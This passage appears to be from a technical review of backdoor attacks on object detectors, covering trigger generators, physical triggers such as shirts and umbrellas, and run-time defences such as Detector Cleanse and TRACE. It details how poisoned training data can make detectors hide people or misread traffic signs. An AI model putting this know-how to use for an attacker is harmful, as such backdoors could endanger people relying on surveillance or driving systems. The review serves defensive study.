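The difficulty is the number of possible effects. Lu and colleagues count K² − K + 4 for a detector with K classes, or 384 for VOC and 6,324 for COCO. Their formula counts (K − 1)² ways to turn one class into another, but each of the K classes can become any of the K − 1 others, which gives K(K − 1) ways, so the totals should be slightly higher, at 403 and 6,403. A network that had to memorise a separate trigger for each effect would probably fail at most of them.

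Lu and colleagues avoid this by describing every effect with two lists of K zeros and ones. One list marks the classes to remove and the other the classes to generate:

| Effect | Removal list | Generation list |
|---|---|---|
| Hide every person | 1 for "person", 0 elsewhere | all 0 |
| Turn every person into a bus | 1 for "person", 0 elsewhere | 1 for "bus", 0 elsewhere |
| Turn every dog into a bus | 1 for "dog", 0 elsewhere | 1 for "bus", 0 elsewhere |

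The generator has one part for each list. Each part outputs a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, and the trigger is the sum of the two patches. The trigger for relabelling a person as a bus combines a pattern for "remove person" with a pattern for "generate bus", and both patterns also occur in other triggers. According to Lu and colleagues, the detector has to learn K + 1 patterns of each kind and how they combine. For COCO, that is 162 patterns instead of more than 6,000.

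The attacker limits the trigger to changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tiles it across the whole image. A VOC image at the training size of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 660 complete copies. A single large pattern would work less well, because a detector classifies each object mainly from the part of the image around it, which would contain only a fragment of the pattern. With tiling, most objects contain at least one complete copy.

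### Balancing the classes

For VOC, the program trains on eight images at a time and poisons four. For each of the four, it picks a random effect, uses the generator to make the matching trigger, adds the trigger to the image and edits the annotations to fit. It then updates the detector and the generator together, using the ordinary detection loss. This trains the generator to make patterns that the detector can tell apart, and the detector to produce the effect that each one signals.

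If the program picked the images at random, two features of the data would interfere with the attack. First, VOC has 21 times as many people as buses, and Lu and colleagues found that the most common classes are the hardest to manipulate. Second, different classes often appear in the same image. When the program poisons an image to hide a chair with a person in it, the person keeps a correct box. The detector is therefore trained again to find people while a trigger is present, which counteracts its training to hide them.

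The program therefore chooses the poisoned images by two rules, which Lu and colleagues call strategic batching. It is more likely to choose images with common classes, so that the detector trains on the hard cases more often, and less likely to choose images in which a common class would appear but be unaffected by the attack. The attacks on specific classes failed without strategic batching and became much weaker without tiling. Without the two separate lists, every kind of attack became much weaker.

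The attack success rates below are with all three components. For "One class", the attacker picks the class to hide, or the pair of classes for relabelling, and the rate is averaged over the choices tested.

| Detector and dataset | Hide everything | Hide one class | Relabel everything | Relabel one class | Add objects | Loss of clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 88.8% | 2.8 |
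| DETR, VOC | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 98.3% | 2.9 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 98.1% | 2.7 |
| DETR, COCO | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% | 99.3% | 3.2 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% | 49.0% | 1.2 |

Indiscriminate attacks almost always work on Faster R-CNN and DETR. Attacks that target a chosen class are less reliable, especially on COCO, where hiding one class succeeds a little more than half the time.

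The figures for relabelling one class need the most caution. According to the paper's appendix, the 80.6% success rate comes from a test on only five classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike), which form 20 ordered pairs, though the paper presents it as covering hundreds of combinations, from any class to any other. The test also counts a success if a box of the new class overlaps the object, even if the old label remains. Dunnett and colleagues found that BadDet's relabelling often left both labels.

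Two other definitions of success are also lenient. An attempt to add objects succeeds if the detector outputs at least one more box for the triggered image than for the clean one. An attempt to relabel everything succeeds for an object if no box of its old class remains, so an object that vanishes counts as relabelled.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on one class sometimes disturbs the others, particularly if the target is a common class such as "person". The attacker also can't set the size or position of a box, or hide the person next to a car while leaving the one across the street visible.

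The attack as described needs control over training, because the generator and the detector learn together. One experiment suggests that joint training is not essential. Lu and colleagues froze trained generators and used their triggers to train other types of detectors. Most success rates barely changed, although attacks on specific classes lost some of their effect and YOLOv3 did worse than the other two. An attacker with a trained generator could in principle publish a poisoned dataset, but half of the images would have to carry triggers, and the dataset's users would not apply strategic batching.

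The counterpart for classifiers is Marksman, whose trigger can select any target class. With 20 classes, it has 20 possible effects instead of about 400, and the trigger can cover the whole image without tiling. Lu and colleagues adapted Marksman to Faster R-CNN on VOC, where it relabelled a chosen class in 32.5% of cases. BadNets, with a separate trigger for each effect, did so in 9.7%.

### A trigger computed for each image

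AnywhereDoor uses the same pattern on every image. Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, adapts the pattern to each image and restricts it to the region that the attacker wants to affect:

T(x) = x + μ ⊙ g(x)

Here x is the image, and the autoencoder g takes x and returns a small change for every pixel. The mask μ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so pixels outside the region don't change. No pixel may change by more than ε, which is 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Shin starts training with a limit of 0.05, which is easier to learn from, and lowers it later.

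Training adjusts both networks at every step. The detector minimises

0.5 × L(clean image, true annotations) + 0.5 × L(triggered image, edited annotations)

and the autoencoder minimises only the loss on triggered images. It thus searches for whatever faint pattern most easily pushes the detector towards the false annotations. Once the autoencoder stops changing much, Shin freezes it and trains the detector alone.

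The mask lets the attacker target individual objects, but it causes a problem when boxes overlap. Suppose a photograph shows a rider on a horse, and the attacker puts the trigger in the rider's box and deletes that box from the annotations. Part of the trigger is also in the horse's box, which is still annotated, so the detector gets contradictory training signals about the same pixels. Shin solves this by poisoning the horse too, then any object that overlaps the horse, and so on until no remaining box overlaps a poisoned one.

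With relabelling, the detector could also learn from the border of the masked region that a faint rectangle means a new object. In 20% of cases, Shin therefore applies the trigger to the whole image and relabels every object in it.

To add an object, the attacker picks a rectangle in any position and of any size above a minimum, and fills it with the trigger. The false box in the annotations has the same corners, so the attacker can choose the size of each false object when using the backdoor, unlike in BadDet.

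Shin trained and tested the detectors on VOC, with these success rates:

| Detector | Disappearance | Misclassification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.30% | 95.02% | 87.11% |
| YOLOv3 | 99.44% | 96.52% | 95.17% |
| YOLOv5 | 99.87% | 96.23% | 93.40% |

Clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points. Hiding objects was easier than adding them, the reverse of BadDet's result. This is probably because Shin's detectors have no conspicuous chessboard to learn as an object, and have to work out the outline of an almost invisible rectangle precisely enough to reach an IoU of 0.5. Hiding an object doesn't require that precision, and the autoencoder can tailor the pattern to the features it has to suppress.

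"Invisible" here means that the changes are small. Shin notes that a region with altered pixels can still stand out on a plain background, where the viewer can compare it with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues argue that cameras have difficulty capturing such small changes, so printing the pattern and attaching it to an object would probably fail. The attacker instead has to change the image file or video signal after the camera has recorded it, and has to run the autoencoder on every image.

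Shin assumes full access to training, which the joint optimisation requires. The method follows LIRA, a classifier attack that also trains a trigger generator together with the victim model. LIRA needs no mask because a classifier assigns one label to the whole image.

*Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to generate visible triggers and another to generate invisible ones, and shows that the trigger at test time can differ from the one in training. It reports that, in tests on YOLOv5 and YOLOv7, the visible triggers reduced mAP by 70.0% and the invisible ones by 84.5%.

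An attacker can also make a trigger blend in without changing the loss. In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) used a segmentation model to outline each death cap in a set of mushroom photographs, put a circle of the mushroom's own dominant colour in the middle and changed the label to an edible species. YOLOv7, trained normally on these images, then reported every triggered death cap in the test as edible. However, its precision on clean images fell by 10 points for death caps and 13.5 for the edible species, and checking each class separately could reveal this drop.

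## Triggers in the physical world

An attacker who can't access a camera's image files can still put a trigger where the camera will record it, for example by printing it on a shirt or sticking it on a road sign. But the attacker then loses control over the pixels that the detector receives.

### From the shirt to the detector

Suppose a shirt has a print 30 cm wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The print's width in the image, in pixels, is

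1,000 × 0.3 m / distance

or 100 pixels at 3 metres, 30 at 10 metres and 18 at 17 metres. If the software shrinks each frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before detection, only 33, 10 and 6 pixels remain. Liu and colleagues' 50-pixel trigger for DETR had already lost most of its effect at 10 pixels.

A flat print also looks half as wide when the wearer turns by 60 degrees, and folds distort it further. A person walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second, 3 metres from the camera, moves 500 pixels per second, so an exposure of a fiftieth of a second blurs the print by 10 pixels. Sunlight and shade change its colours, and an arm or a bag can cover part of it.

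Researchers first encountered these problems with adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to fool a network that has no backdoor. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes a test in which a camera moved past printed, altered stop signs as a car would. The signs did not reliably fool the YOLO detector, probably because the distance kept changing.

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* that backdoors should work better in the physical world than adversarial patches. The pattern of an adversarial patch depends on the model it has to fool, while a backdoor attacker can pick an ordinary object and train the detector to respond to it.

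### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

According to *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) was the first attack to use a T-shirt as the trigger. Several of its authors also worked on the 2025 evaluation, which uses a plain blue shirt that cost about $3.50 from a Chinese online shop. A detector with the backdoor fails to detect anyone wearing the shirt.

The team took 552 training photographs and filmed 19 test videos with student volunteers, about 11,800 frames in total. The videos vary in lighting, angle, distance and number of people, and one scene is a crowded underground cafeteria. The 2022 paper also used 19 videos, so the 2025 results probably extend the same tests rather than independently repeat them.

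Ma and colleagues tried three ways to backdoor the detector. In the first, the attacker supplies only poisoned data. In the second, the attacker trains the detector for the victim. In the third, the victim downloads a backdoored detector and adapts it to new classes.

When the attacker supplied the data or did the training, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet missed the wearer in more than 98% of frames on average in nearly all six general scenarios. Faster R-CNN resisted poisoned data even at a poisoning rate of 3%, just as it had resisted TransCAB's hidden images. With the same poisoned data but an altered loss function, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose to as much as 94%. After a victim adapted a backdoored CenterNet to new classes, the average ASR was 78%.

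Distance and light affected the results most, because they determine how well the camera captures the shirt. Zhao and colleagues put the range of the 2022 attack at about 10 metres. They also note that the team behind it added training photographs from conditions in which the attack had worked poorly. An attacker could do the same, but if the team identified those conditions in the test scenes, the success rates may overstate how well the attack works elsewhere.

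If the trigger is a shirt that anyone can buy, the detector would also miss strangers who wear it, which could expose the backdoor. It might respond to similar shirts as well. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the detector on people in shirts of the same style but other colours, which they found earlier work had not done.

*Physical Backdoor* describes triggers that don't depend on visible colour because they target thermal infrared detectors, which sense heat instead of visible light. Their effect depends strongly on their temperature, as well as their size and material. The attack success rate reached 98.21% in digital tests.

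### Why pasted triggers fail on real signs

Gu and colleagues fooled a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note, but they reported only one photograph of it. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested physical attacks systematically, as described on their study's project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*. They filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, and tested several detector designs.

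According to Dunnett and colleagues, attacks trained with synthetic triggers, including BadDet, carried over poorly to physical traffic signs. A square pasted into training images has sharp edges, sides parallel to the frame and the same colours every time. A sticker on a real sign has none of these fixed features, so a network that learned to rely on them may not recognise it. The sticker's size also varies more for a detector, which has to find it on signs near and far, than for a classifier, which usually gets a cropped sign that fills the picture.

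Doan and colleagues' own attack, called Morphing or Morph, adds more of this variation to the poisoned images. The attacker's program simulates geometric changes to the trigger to produce many training samples, so the same real object can appear at different angles and sizes without being photographed in each position.

In some of the published demonstration clips, the trigger makes the detector miss stop, give-way, T-junction, right-turn and 80 km/h signs. In others, the detector mistakes give-way and 80 km/h signs for 110 km/h signs, and cars for motorcycles. The clips show that these effects can occur on real roads, but not how often.

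When Dunnett and colleagues re-tested Morph, it hid few signs from FCOS and Faster R-CNN. They used pasted triggers on another dataset, so the result doesn't contradict Doan and colleagues' road tests, but it suggests that simulated variation alone doesn't make an attack work on every detector. BadDet+ hid most of the photographed signs from every detector tested.

### A trigger that grows and shrinks with the object

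A printed trigger covers the same fraction of its wearer's width at any distance from the camera. BadDet instead used a 29-pixel square on every person, which can cover most of a distant person but only a small part of a nearby one. Its training images therefore contain many combinations of trigger size and person size that a printed trigger would never produce.

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, set the trigger's width and height in proportion to each person's bounding box. The trigger is a picture of a face, and the false annotation is a box of zero size labelled as background. They assume the attacker controls the training of a YOLOv5 detector but not its architecture.

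On COCO, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the variable-size trigger hid 85.86% of people, compared with 20.35% for Qian and colleagues' version of BadDet. That gap probably overstates the benefit of varying the trigger's size, because when they trained with fixed triggers of 20 to 120 pixels, the attack success rate ranged from 31.15% to 50.42%, so the best fixed trigger was about 35 points behind. Four methods borrowed from physical attacks on classifiers, which varied only the trigger's distance, rotation, brightness or noise, reached between 17% and 24%.

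Scaling handles only changes in distance. To handle light, rain and blur, Qian and colleagues add a step they call malicious adversarial training. They first search for a change to the trigger's pixels that alters the network's internal features as much as possible while moving the prediction back towards the true annotation, so that the detector finds the person again. They then train the detector to miss the person despite that change. The fine-tuning defence against BadDet+ uses the same two steps for the opposite purpose.

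The next table gives the ASR on COCO images after simulated disturbances, for detectors trained with and without the extra step.

| Disturbance | Variable size only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.70% | 82.14% |
| Motion blur, degree 20 | 76.28% | 81.46% |
| Motion blur, degree 50 | 21.19% | 34.06% |
| Rain, 250 drops | 69.38% | 76.25% |
| Colour saturation × 0.6 | 38.58% | 64.71% |
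| Colour saturation × 1.2 | 15.98% | 37.95% |

The extra training helps in every row but can't restore lost detail. With strong blur, the detector finds two thirds of the people again. Changing the saturation also only roughly imitates a change in lighting, since it alters the whole picture evenly and casts no shadows.

Qian and colleagues also built three-dimensional scenes to control each condition exactly. The full attack hid the person in 100% of images at 2 metres, 83% at 7 metres and 79% at 12 metres. At the same distances, the baseline backdoor succeeded in 92%, 17% and 12.5%. Turning the person weakened the full attack more than distance did. At 60 degrees, it worked in 29% of images and the baseline in 4%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images.

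Finally, they printed the face on a real T-shirt and recorded nine smartphone videos, three in each setting. These are the average shares of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Setting | No backdoor | Baseline backdoor | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3.0% | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Rooftop, sunny | 2.3% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| Rooftop, rain | 1.5% | 5.2% | 68.8% |

The unpoisoned detector almost always found the wearer in the same footage, so the backdoor caused most of the misses. The attack's success rate ranged from 36% to 78% across videos, below the 81% to 86% on undisturbed COCO images. It was highest in the rain, perhaps because an overcast sky gives softer light. Very bright light also weakened the attack in the rendered scenes. But with only three videos per setting, the wearer's distance and angle could explain the difference between settings equally well.

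### A person under an umbrella

Zhao and colleagues avoid the difficulty of recognising a print by making the trigger a relation between two objects. Their main example is a person under an open umbrella. The umbrella's colour and the person's identity don't matter, as long as the two bounding boxes are in the right positions.

To choose a pair of classes, the attacker scores each pair by the sum of two quantities, the share of samples in which their boxes overlap and the average intersection over union (IoU) of those boxes. A high score indicates objects that people often use together. The attacker then looks through the dataset for a common arrangement of the two objects and turns it into a rule about box coordinates. For a person and an umbrella, the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie between the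 left and right edges of the umbrella's box.

Suppose an umbrella's box runs from (100, 50) to (260, 130) and a person's from (140, 100) to (220, 400). The person's top edge, at 100, is between the umbrella's top and bottom edges, at 50 and 130. The person's sides, at 140 and 220, are between the umbrella's sides, at 100 and 260, so the pair satisfies the rule. If the umbrella moves 50 pixels to the right, its left edge is at 150, which is to the right of the person's left edge at 140, and the pair no longer satisfies the rule.

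The attacker applies the rule to the existing annotations and edits only these, leaving the images unchanged. In COCO, the rule selects 1,779 of 118,287 images, or 1.5%. For each matching pair, the attacker either relabels the person as "stop sign" or deletes the person's box. The attack extends the labels-only approach, which Chen and colleagues had tested on multi-label classifiers, to detectors. Because the two objects touch, the image region a detector uses to classify one usually includes the other.

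Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this inside YOLOv3, which makes predictions on grids of several sizes. The 40 by 40 grid responded to the arrangement, but the finer 80 by 80 grid did not, probably because each of its cells depends on a part of the image too small to include both the person and the umbrella.

They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the poisoned data with standard settings and recorded nine videos with an iPhone 13. In the first six, a person kept the umbrella overhead at distances of 1 to 17 metres, in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun. One video shows the person from every side. In the last three, the umbrella moved in and out of the triggering position, and they used a different person or umbrella.

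| Test | YOLOv3, relabelled | YOLOv3, hidden | YOLOv8, relabelled | YOLOv8, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady umbrella | 99.67% | 99.66% | 99.18% | 98.80% |
| Moving umbrella, rule satisfied | 97.96% | 95.38% | 96.56% | 95.94% |
| Moving umbrella, rule not satisfied | 1.13% | 0.47% | 3.92% | 1.62% |

These rates are much higher than those of Qian and colleagues, and the attack still worked in more than 96% of frames in the video that reached 17 metres. An umbrella is still recognisable from behind or in poor light, and the detector had already learned to recognise umbrellas before the attack. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two teams used different scenes, detectors and people. Zhao and colleagues' tables also contain no rates for an unpoisoned detector, so some of the "hidden" frames may be ordinary misses.

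The last row of the table gives false activations. In one video, YOLOv8 relabelled the person in 10.99% of the frames where the rule did not hold. Most errors occurred near the limits of the rule, where a shift of a few pixels determines whether the backdoor should activate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker use a larger umbrella or hold it more carefully.

The same method can attack both objects at once. YOLOv3 gave both the person and the umbrella false labels in 99.99% of frames in one attack, and missed both in 95.41% in another. Because the attacker adds no images, the arrangement must already be common enough in the training data to reach a poisoning rate of about 0.9%, where the attack became reliable.

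A common arrangement of objects can activate the backdoor with no attacker present, a disadvantage it shares with Chen and colleagues' traffic-light backdoor. Mean average precision (mAP) on clean COCO images fell by less than a point, but a user who tested the detector on a rainy day could discover the backdoor. *Phantom* describes a related attack that also uses interactions between objects but works by interfering with non-maximum suppression.

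### A mug from every side

Liu and colleagues return to a single object, a mug, as the trigger. They developed *DETOUR* after finding that a DETR backdoor works mainly near the position where the trigger appeared in training. They call this the trigger radiating effect and measure it as the average attack success rate over a grid of test positions.

Alternating between two training positions raised this average from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, but the effect was still concentrated around those positions. *DETOUR* therefore varies the mug's position throughout training, along with its size and which side of it faces the camera.

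The attacker photographs the mug from several angles. For each poisoned image, the training program picks one photograph at random, resizes it within set limits and inserts it at a random place. The limits are needed because the network's early layers can fail to register a very small mug, and a very large one damages ordinary detection. The annotations change according to the attacker's goal, as in BadDet, and the detector then trains with its usual loss.

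The tests used DETR on COCO, with a poisoning rate of 30% for relabelling and 70% for disappearance. Rates this high make sense only for an attacker who supplies the finished detector. A BadNets-style baseline, trained with the patch in one fixed position, relabelled objects throughout the image in 85.23% of cases when the patch appeared in that position, but in 4.45% on average over the grid. The success rates of the baseline's two disappearance attacks fell from 96.66% to 16.15% and from 99.55% to 9.72%.

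Liu and colleagues report that *DETOUR* improves the attack success rate over other attacks by 36.62%, and the average over positions by 70.81%, without loss of clean accuracy. The improvement in the average is more relevant for a camera, because an attacker can put a mug on a table but can't choose where in the frame it will appear.

These scores come from COCO photographs with pictures of the real mug inserted digitally. The insertion formula adds the mug's pixel values to those of the image, so the background shows through. A real mug blocks the background, casts a shadow and takes on the colour of the light around it. *DETOUR*'s results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can tolerate changes in position, size and viewing angle, but weaker evidence that a physical trigger would work in front of a camera.

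### How close the trials come to a deployed system

The frame counts in these studies make the evidence look larger than it is. Zhao and colleagues recorded 17,100 frames at 60 per second, which is less than five minutes of film. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the nine videos are closer to nine trials than to 17,100. The 19 T-shirt videos cover more situations, and Ma and colleagues released their dataset so that others could check the results. They criticise some earlier studies for publishing only selected frames.

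The researchers also chose the places, people and cameras. An attacker could wait for good light or stand close to the lens, but would not normally choose the camera's height, its exposure time or the software that compresses and resizes its images.

A test for driving also needs a moving camera. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed one, while Doan and colleagues filmed from cars and drones. *ShapeShifter* (2018), a study of adversarial examples, shows how to add a good control to such a test. The researchers placed an altered stop sign next to a real one and drove towards both at 5 to 15 miles per hour, starting about 200 feet away. If the detector had missed the real sign, that would have shown that the conditions were to blame, not the alteration.

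The success rates of the clothing and umbrella attacks are the share of frames in which the detector gave the wrong output, but many systems combine detections over time and keep track of a person through short gaps. A tracker might drop a person only after 30 frames in a row without a detection. In Qian and colleagues' videos, the backdoor hid the person in roughly 60% of frames on average. If frames were independent, the probability of 30 missed detections in a row at that rate would be 0.6³⁰, or less than one in four million. At 99.67%, the rate for relabelling with a steady umbrella, the probability would be about 91%.

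Real misses cluster when the trigger is easy to see, so they are not independent. An attack that works on 60% of frames could hide someone completely for two seconds and then fail for the next second. The longest gap in detection would therefore be more informative than the share of frames missed, and a tester could calculate it from the same videos.

A missing box does not by itself determine what a vehicle does, since the vehicle may also use radar, lidar or a map. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on a traffic sign as its trigger, which the attacker activates with an ultraviolet lamp. Its physical tests cover YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. The evaluation also scores written answers about what the sign is and what the vehicle should do in response. This connects the false detection to a driving decision, but the evaluation does not include a vehicle that carries out the decision.

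## Finding backdoors in detectors

Someone who gets a detector from an outside supplier can examine the model before using it, or check each image for a trigger while the detector runs. Researchers first developed both kinds of check for classifiers, and most of the existing methods work poorly on detectors.

### Why defences for classifiers transfer poorly

STRIP, a run-time check for classifiers, blends each incoming image with a series of clean ones and records how the prediction changes. An ordinary image soon loses its class as other pictures cover it, while a strong trigger keeps pulling the prediction towards the attacker's target. STRIP measures the variation with *entropy*,

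H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a class and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.10, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.50. Unusually low entropy under blending suggests a trigger.

STRIP uses the entropy of a model's class probabilities to detect poisoned inputs. A detector outputs class probabilities for every box, so a defender has to combine many entropies into one score. Chan and colleagues averaged them over all predicted boxes and tested this version of STRIP against the four BadDet attacks, using Faster R-CNN and the VOC 2007 dataset. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, it missed at least 30% of the poisoned images in every attack.

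Averaging entropy over all the boxes in an image hides a trigger that affects only one of them. Chan and colleagues estimated a mean entropy of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for ordinary boxes under blending. Suppose an image has ten boxes, and the one with the trigger has an entropy of 0.05. That box is more than three standard deviations below the mean and would stand out if examined alone, but the image's average falls only from 0.55 to 0.50. If the boxes are independent, an average of ten normally varies by about 0.05, so the image looks normal. After a disappearance attack, the affected object may have no box left to include in the average.

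*Trigger inversion*, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that would activate a suspected backdoor, has a larger search space for detectors than for classifiers. With a classifier, the defender can run one search per class and use the ordinary classification error as the loss, but with a detector the search must also cover where the trigger goes and which box it affects. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of combinations at N × B × B for N classes and B possible boxes. A 300 by 300 pixel image has about two billion possible boxes. The paper reports that several scanners designed for classifiers took an average of 50 hours per model in a competition that allowed ten minutes.

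These scanners also don't treat "background" as a class, which they would need to do to find attacks that hide or add objects. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is another obstacle. The search needs gradients, and no useful gradient passes through NMS because it keeps or deletes whole boxes.

Other kinds of defence did no better. Chan and colleagues tried one-pixel signature, which classifies whole models as clean or backdoored. It classified 17 of 30 detectors correctly, compared with the 15 expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues took ZIP, which cleans images before they reach a classifier, and adapted it to a YOLOv5 detector with a misclassification backdoor. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO from 94.6% to 2.8%, but mean average precision (mAP) was then only 30.6, compared with 52.8 on clean images without the defence. A detector needs an object's edges to place the box,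 while a classifier can often still recognise the object when it is blurred.

### Blending clean features into each box

To avoid the averaging problem, Chan and colleagues designed *Detector Cleanse*, which tests every box separately. The defender first collects 100 features from objects in clean images. When the detector outputs a box, Detector Cleanse blends each of the 100 features into a region of that box, records the class probabilities each time and averages the 100 entropies. It marks the image as poisoned if the result for any box is outside the interval

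[m − Δ, m + Δ]

where m is the mean entropy expected for ordinary boxes and Δ is about two standard deviations. It also returns the position of the suspicious box.

The interval has both a lower and an upper bound because the attacks shift entropy in opposite directions. In the generation and misclassification attacks, the trigger makes the detector assign too high a probability to the target class, so entropy is low. In the disappearance attack, the trigger cancels the object's features without adding those of another class, so the probability spreads across classes and entropy rises. The defense can catch a disappearance attack only if the detector still outputs a low-confidence box on the hidden object.

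The defender needs the class probabilities for each box and a few clean objects, which can come from another dataset. Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 poisoned images from VOC 2007 for each attack. These are the results for m = 0.51 and Δ = 0.3:

| Attack | Poisoned images missed | Clean images rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 4.1% | 4.9% | 91.0% |
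| Regional misclassification | 6.2% | 5.2% | 88.6% |
| Object disappearance | 7.7% | 5.0% | 87.3% |

Global misclassification attacks were the hardest to detect, with a detection accuracy of 82.6%. Chan and colleagues explain that the misclassification attacks sometimes produce low-confidence target-class boxes, whose entropy can fall within the normal range.

The error rates may be twice as high as reported. In every row, the accuracy equals 100% minus both error rates, which is correct only if each rate is a share of all 1,000 images. For object generation, the errors would then be 8.2% of the 500 poisoned images and 9.8% of the 500 clean ones. Even if the rates are doubled, Detector Cleanse does better than the adapted STRIP. With Δ = 0.35, it would reject about 5% of clean images and miss 13% to 18% of poisoned ones in these three attacks.

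Crowded scenes are more prone to false alarms, because one unusual box is enough to reject an image. If each ordinary box had a 5% chance of falling outside the interval, independently of the others, an image with ten boxes would have a 40% chance of a false alarm.

### Changing the background

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a run-time check that works from the detector's final output alone. The defender needs no training data, only background pictures and object images from public sources. TRACE tests separately for false objects and hidden ones. The paper's lead author also led the work on the SPONGE and BLINDING attacks.

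The test for false objects relies on detectors' use of context. A detector's confidence in a car depends partly on the surrounding road, so it changes when the scene changes. Its confidence in a trigger that it has learned to label "person" doesn't depend on context in this way. TRACE faintly blends each of 30 backgrounds into a separate copy of the image and computes the variance of each object's confidence across the copies. The image's score is the lowest variance among its objects. In an example with 50 backgrounds at a blending strength of 0.15, a trigger's confidence had a variance of only 0.008.

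Some real objects are also unusually stable. A stop sign has the same shape and colour everywhere, so detectors recognise it against almost any background. TRACE therefore compares stable objects with reference pictures of their predicted class and ignores those that resemble the pictures.

The detector gives no confidence score for a hidden object, so the second test looks for the trigger itself by checking how consistently the detector recognises a stop sign. TRACE pastes copies of the sign at random places in the image and repeats this 50 times. On a clean image, the detector recognises the sign nearly everywhere. Near a disappearance trigger, its confidence in the sign drops sharply because the trigger also suppresses detections around it. When the sign completely covers the trigger, confidence recovers, and the object that the trigger was hiding may reappear. TRACE measures the jumps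 in the sign's confidence and the appearance of new objects.

The final score combines the two variances:

σ(V_sign) − σ(V_background)

where σ is the sigmoid function. TRACE marks the image as poisoned if the score exceeds a threshold. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so V_background can't exceed 0.25, and σ(V_background) lies between 0.50 and 0.56. The background test can therefore move the score by only about 0.06, and the defender has to set the threshold precisely. Zhang and colleagues report that even an untuned threshold of zero gave a better balance of missed attacks and false alarms than Detector Cleanse at its best threshold.

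TRACE was tested on 42 backdoored detectors, across seven attacks that included the four from BadDet, the zero-size-box attack and BLINDING. Detector Cleanse and STRIP were run on the same test sets. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the attacks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

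| Dataset and detector | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, YOLOv5 | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| COCO, DETR | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.533 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.554 |
| VOC, YOLOv5 | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| VOC, DETR | 0.818 | 0.628 | 0.572 |
| Synthetic traffic signs, YOLOv5 | 0.914 | 0.651 | 0.538 |

Detector Cleanse did much worse in the re-test than in its original evaluation. The two studies used different metrics, and the re-test covered more detectors and attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable. They are still hard to reconcile, because Detector Cleanse also had an AUROC of only about 0.6 in most of the re-tests with BadDet's own attacks.

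Zhang and colleagues also object that Detector Cleanse assumes full knowledge of the attack. That objection seems too strong, because Detector Cleanse derives its entropy interval from clean features alone and flags entropies that are too low or too high. The defender must still assume that the attack will change the entropy of some bounding box.

TRACE did best against BLINDING and worst against Chen and colleagues' clean-image attack, where its AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.853. That attack has no patch for the stop sign to cover, and its trigger consists of ordinary objects, which depend on context as other objects do.

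An attacker who knows about TRACE can train the detector to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss. At the term's highest weight, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.620 for object generation, 0.594 for disappearance and 0.614 for regional misclassification. The backdoors also became weaker, with attack success rates of 73.3%, 58.3% and 68.1% respectively.

They count this trade-off as resistance to adaptive attacks. But for disappearance attacks, a fifth of that weight gave the attacker both a lower AUROC (0.576) and a higher ASR (75.2%). A backdoor that works three times out of four would be a serious threat if the check for it is barely better than guessing.

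TRACE also takes time. With 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs, the detector has to process about 80 versions of every image. Checking every image from a camera that records 30 per second would require about 2,400 detector runs per second.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

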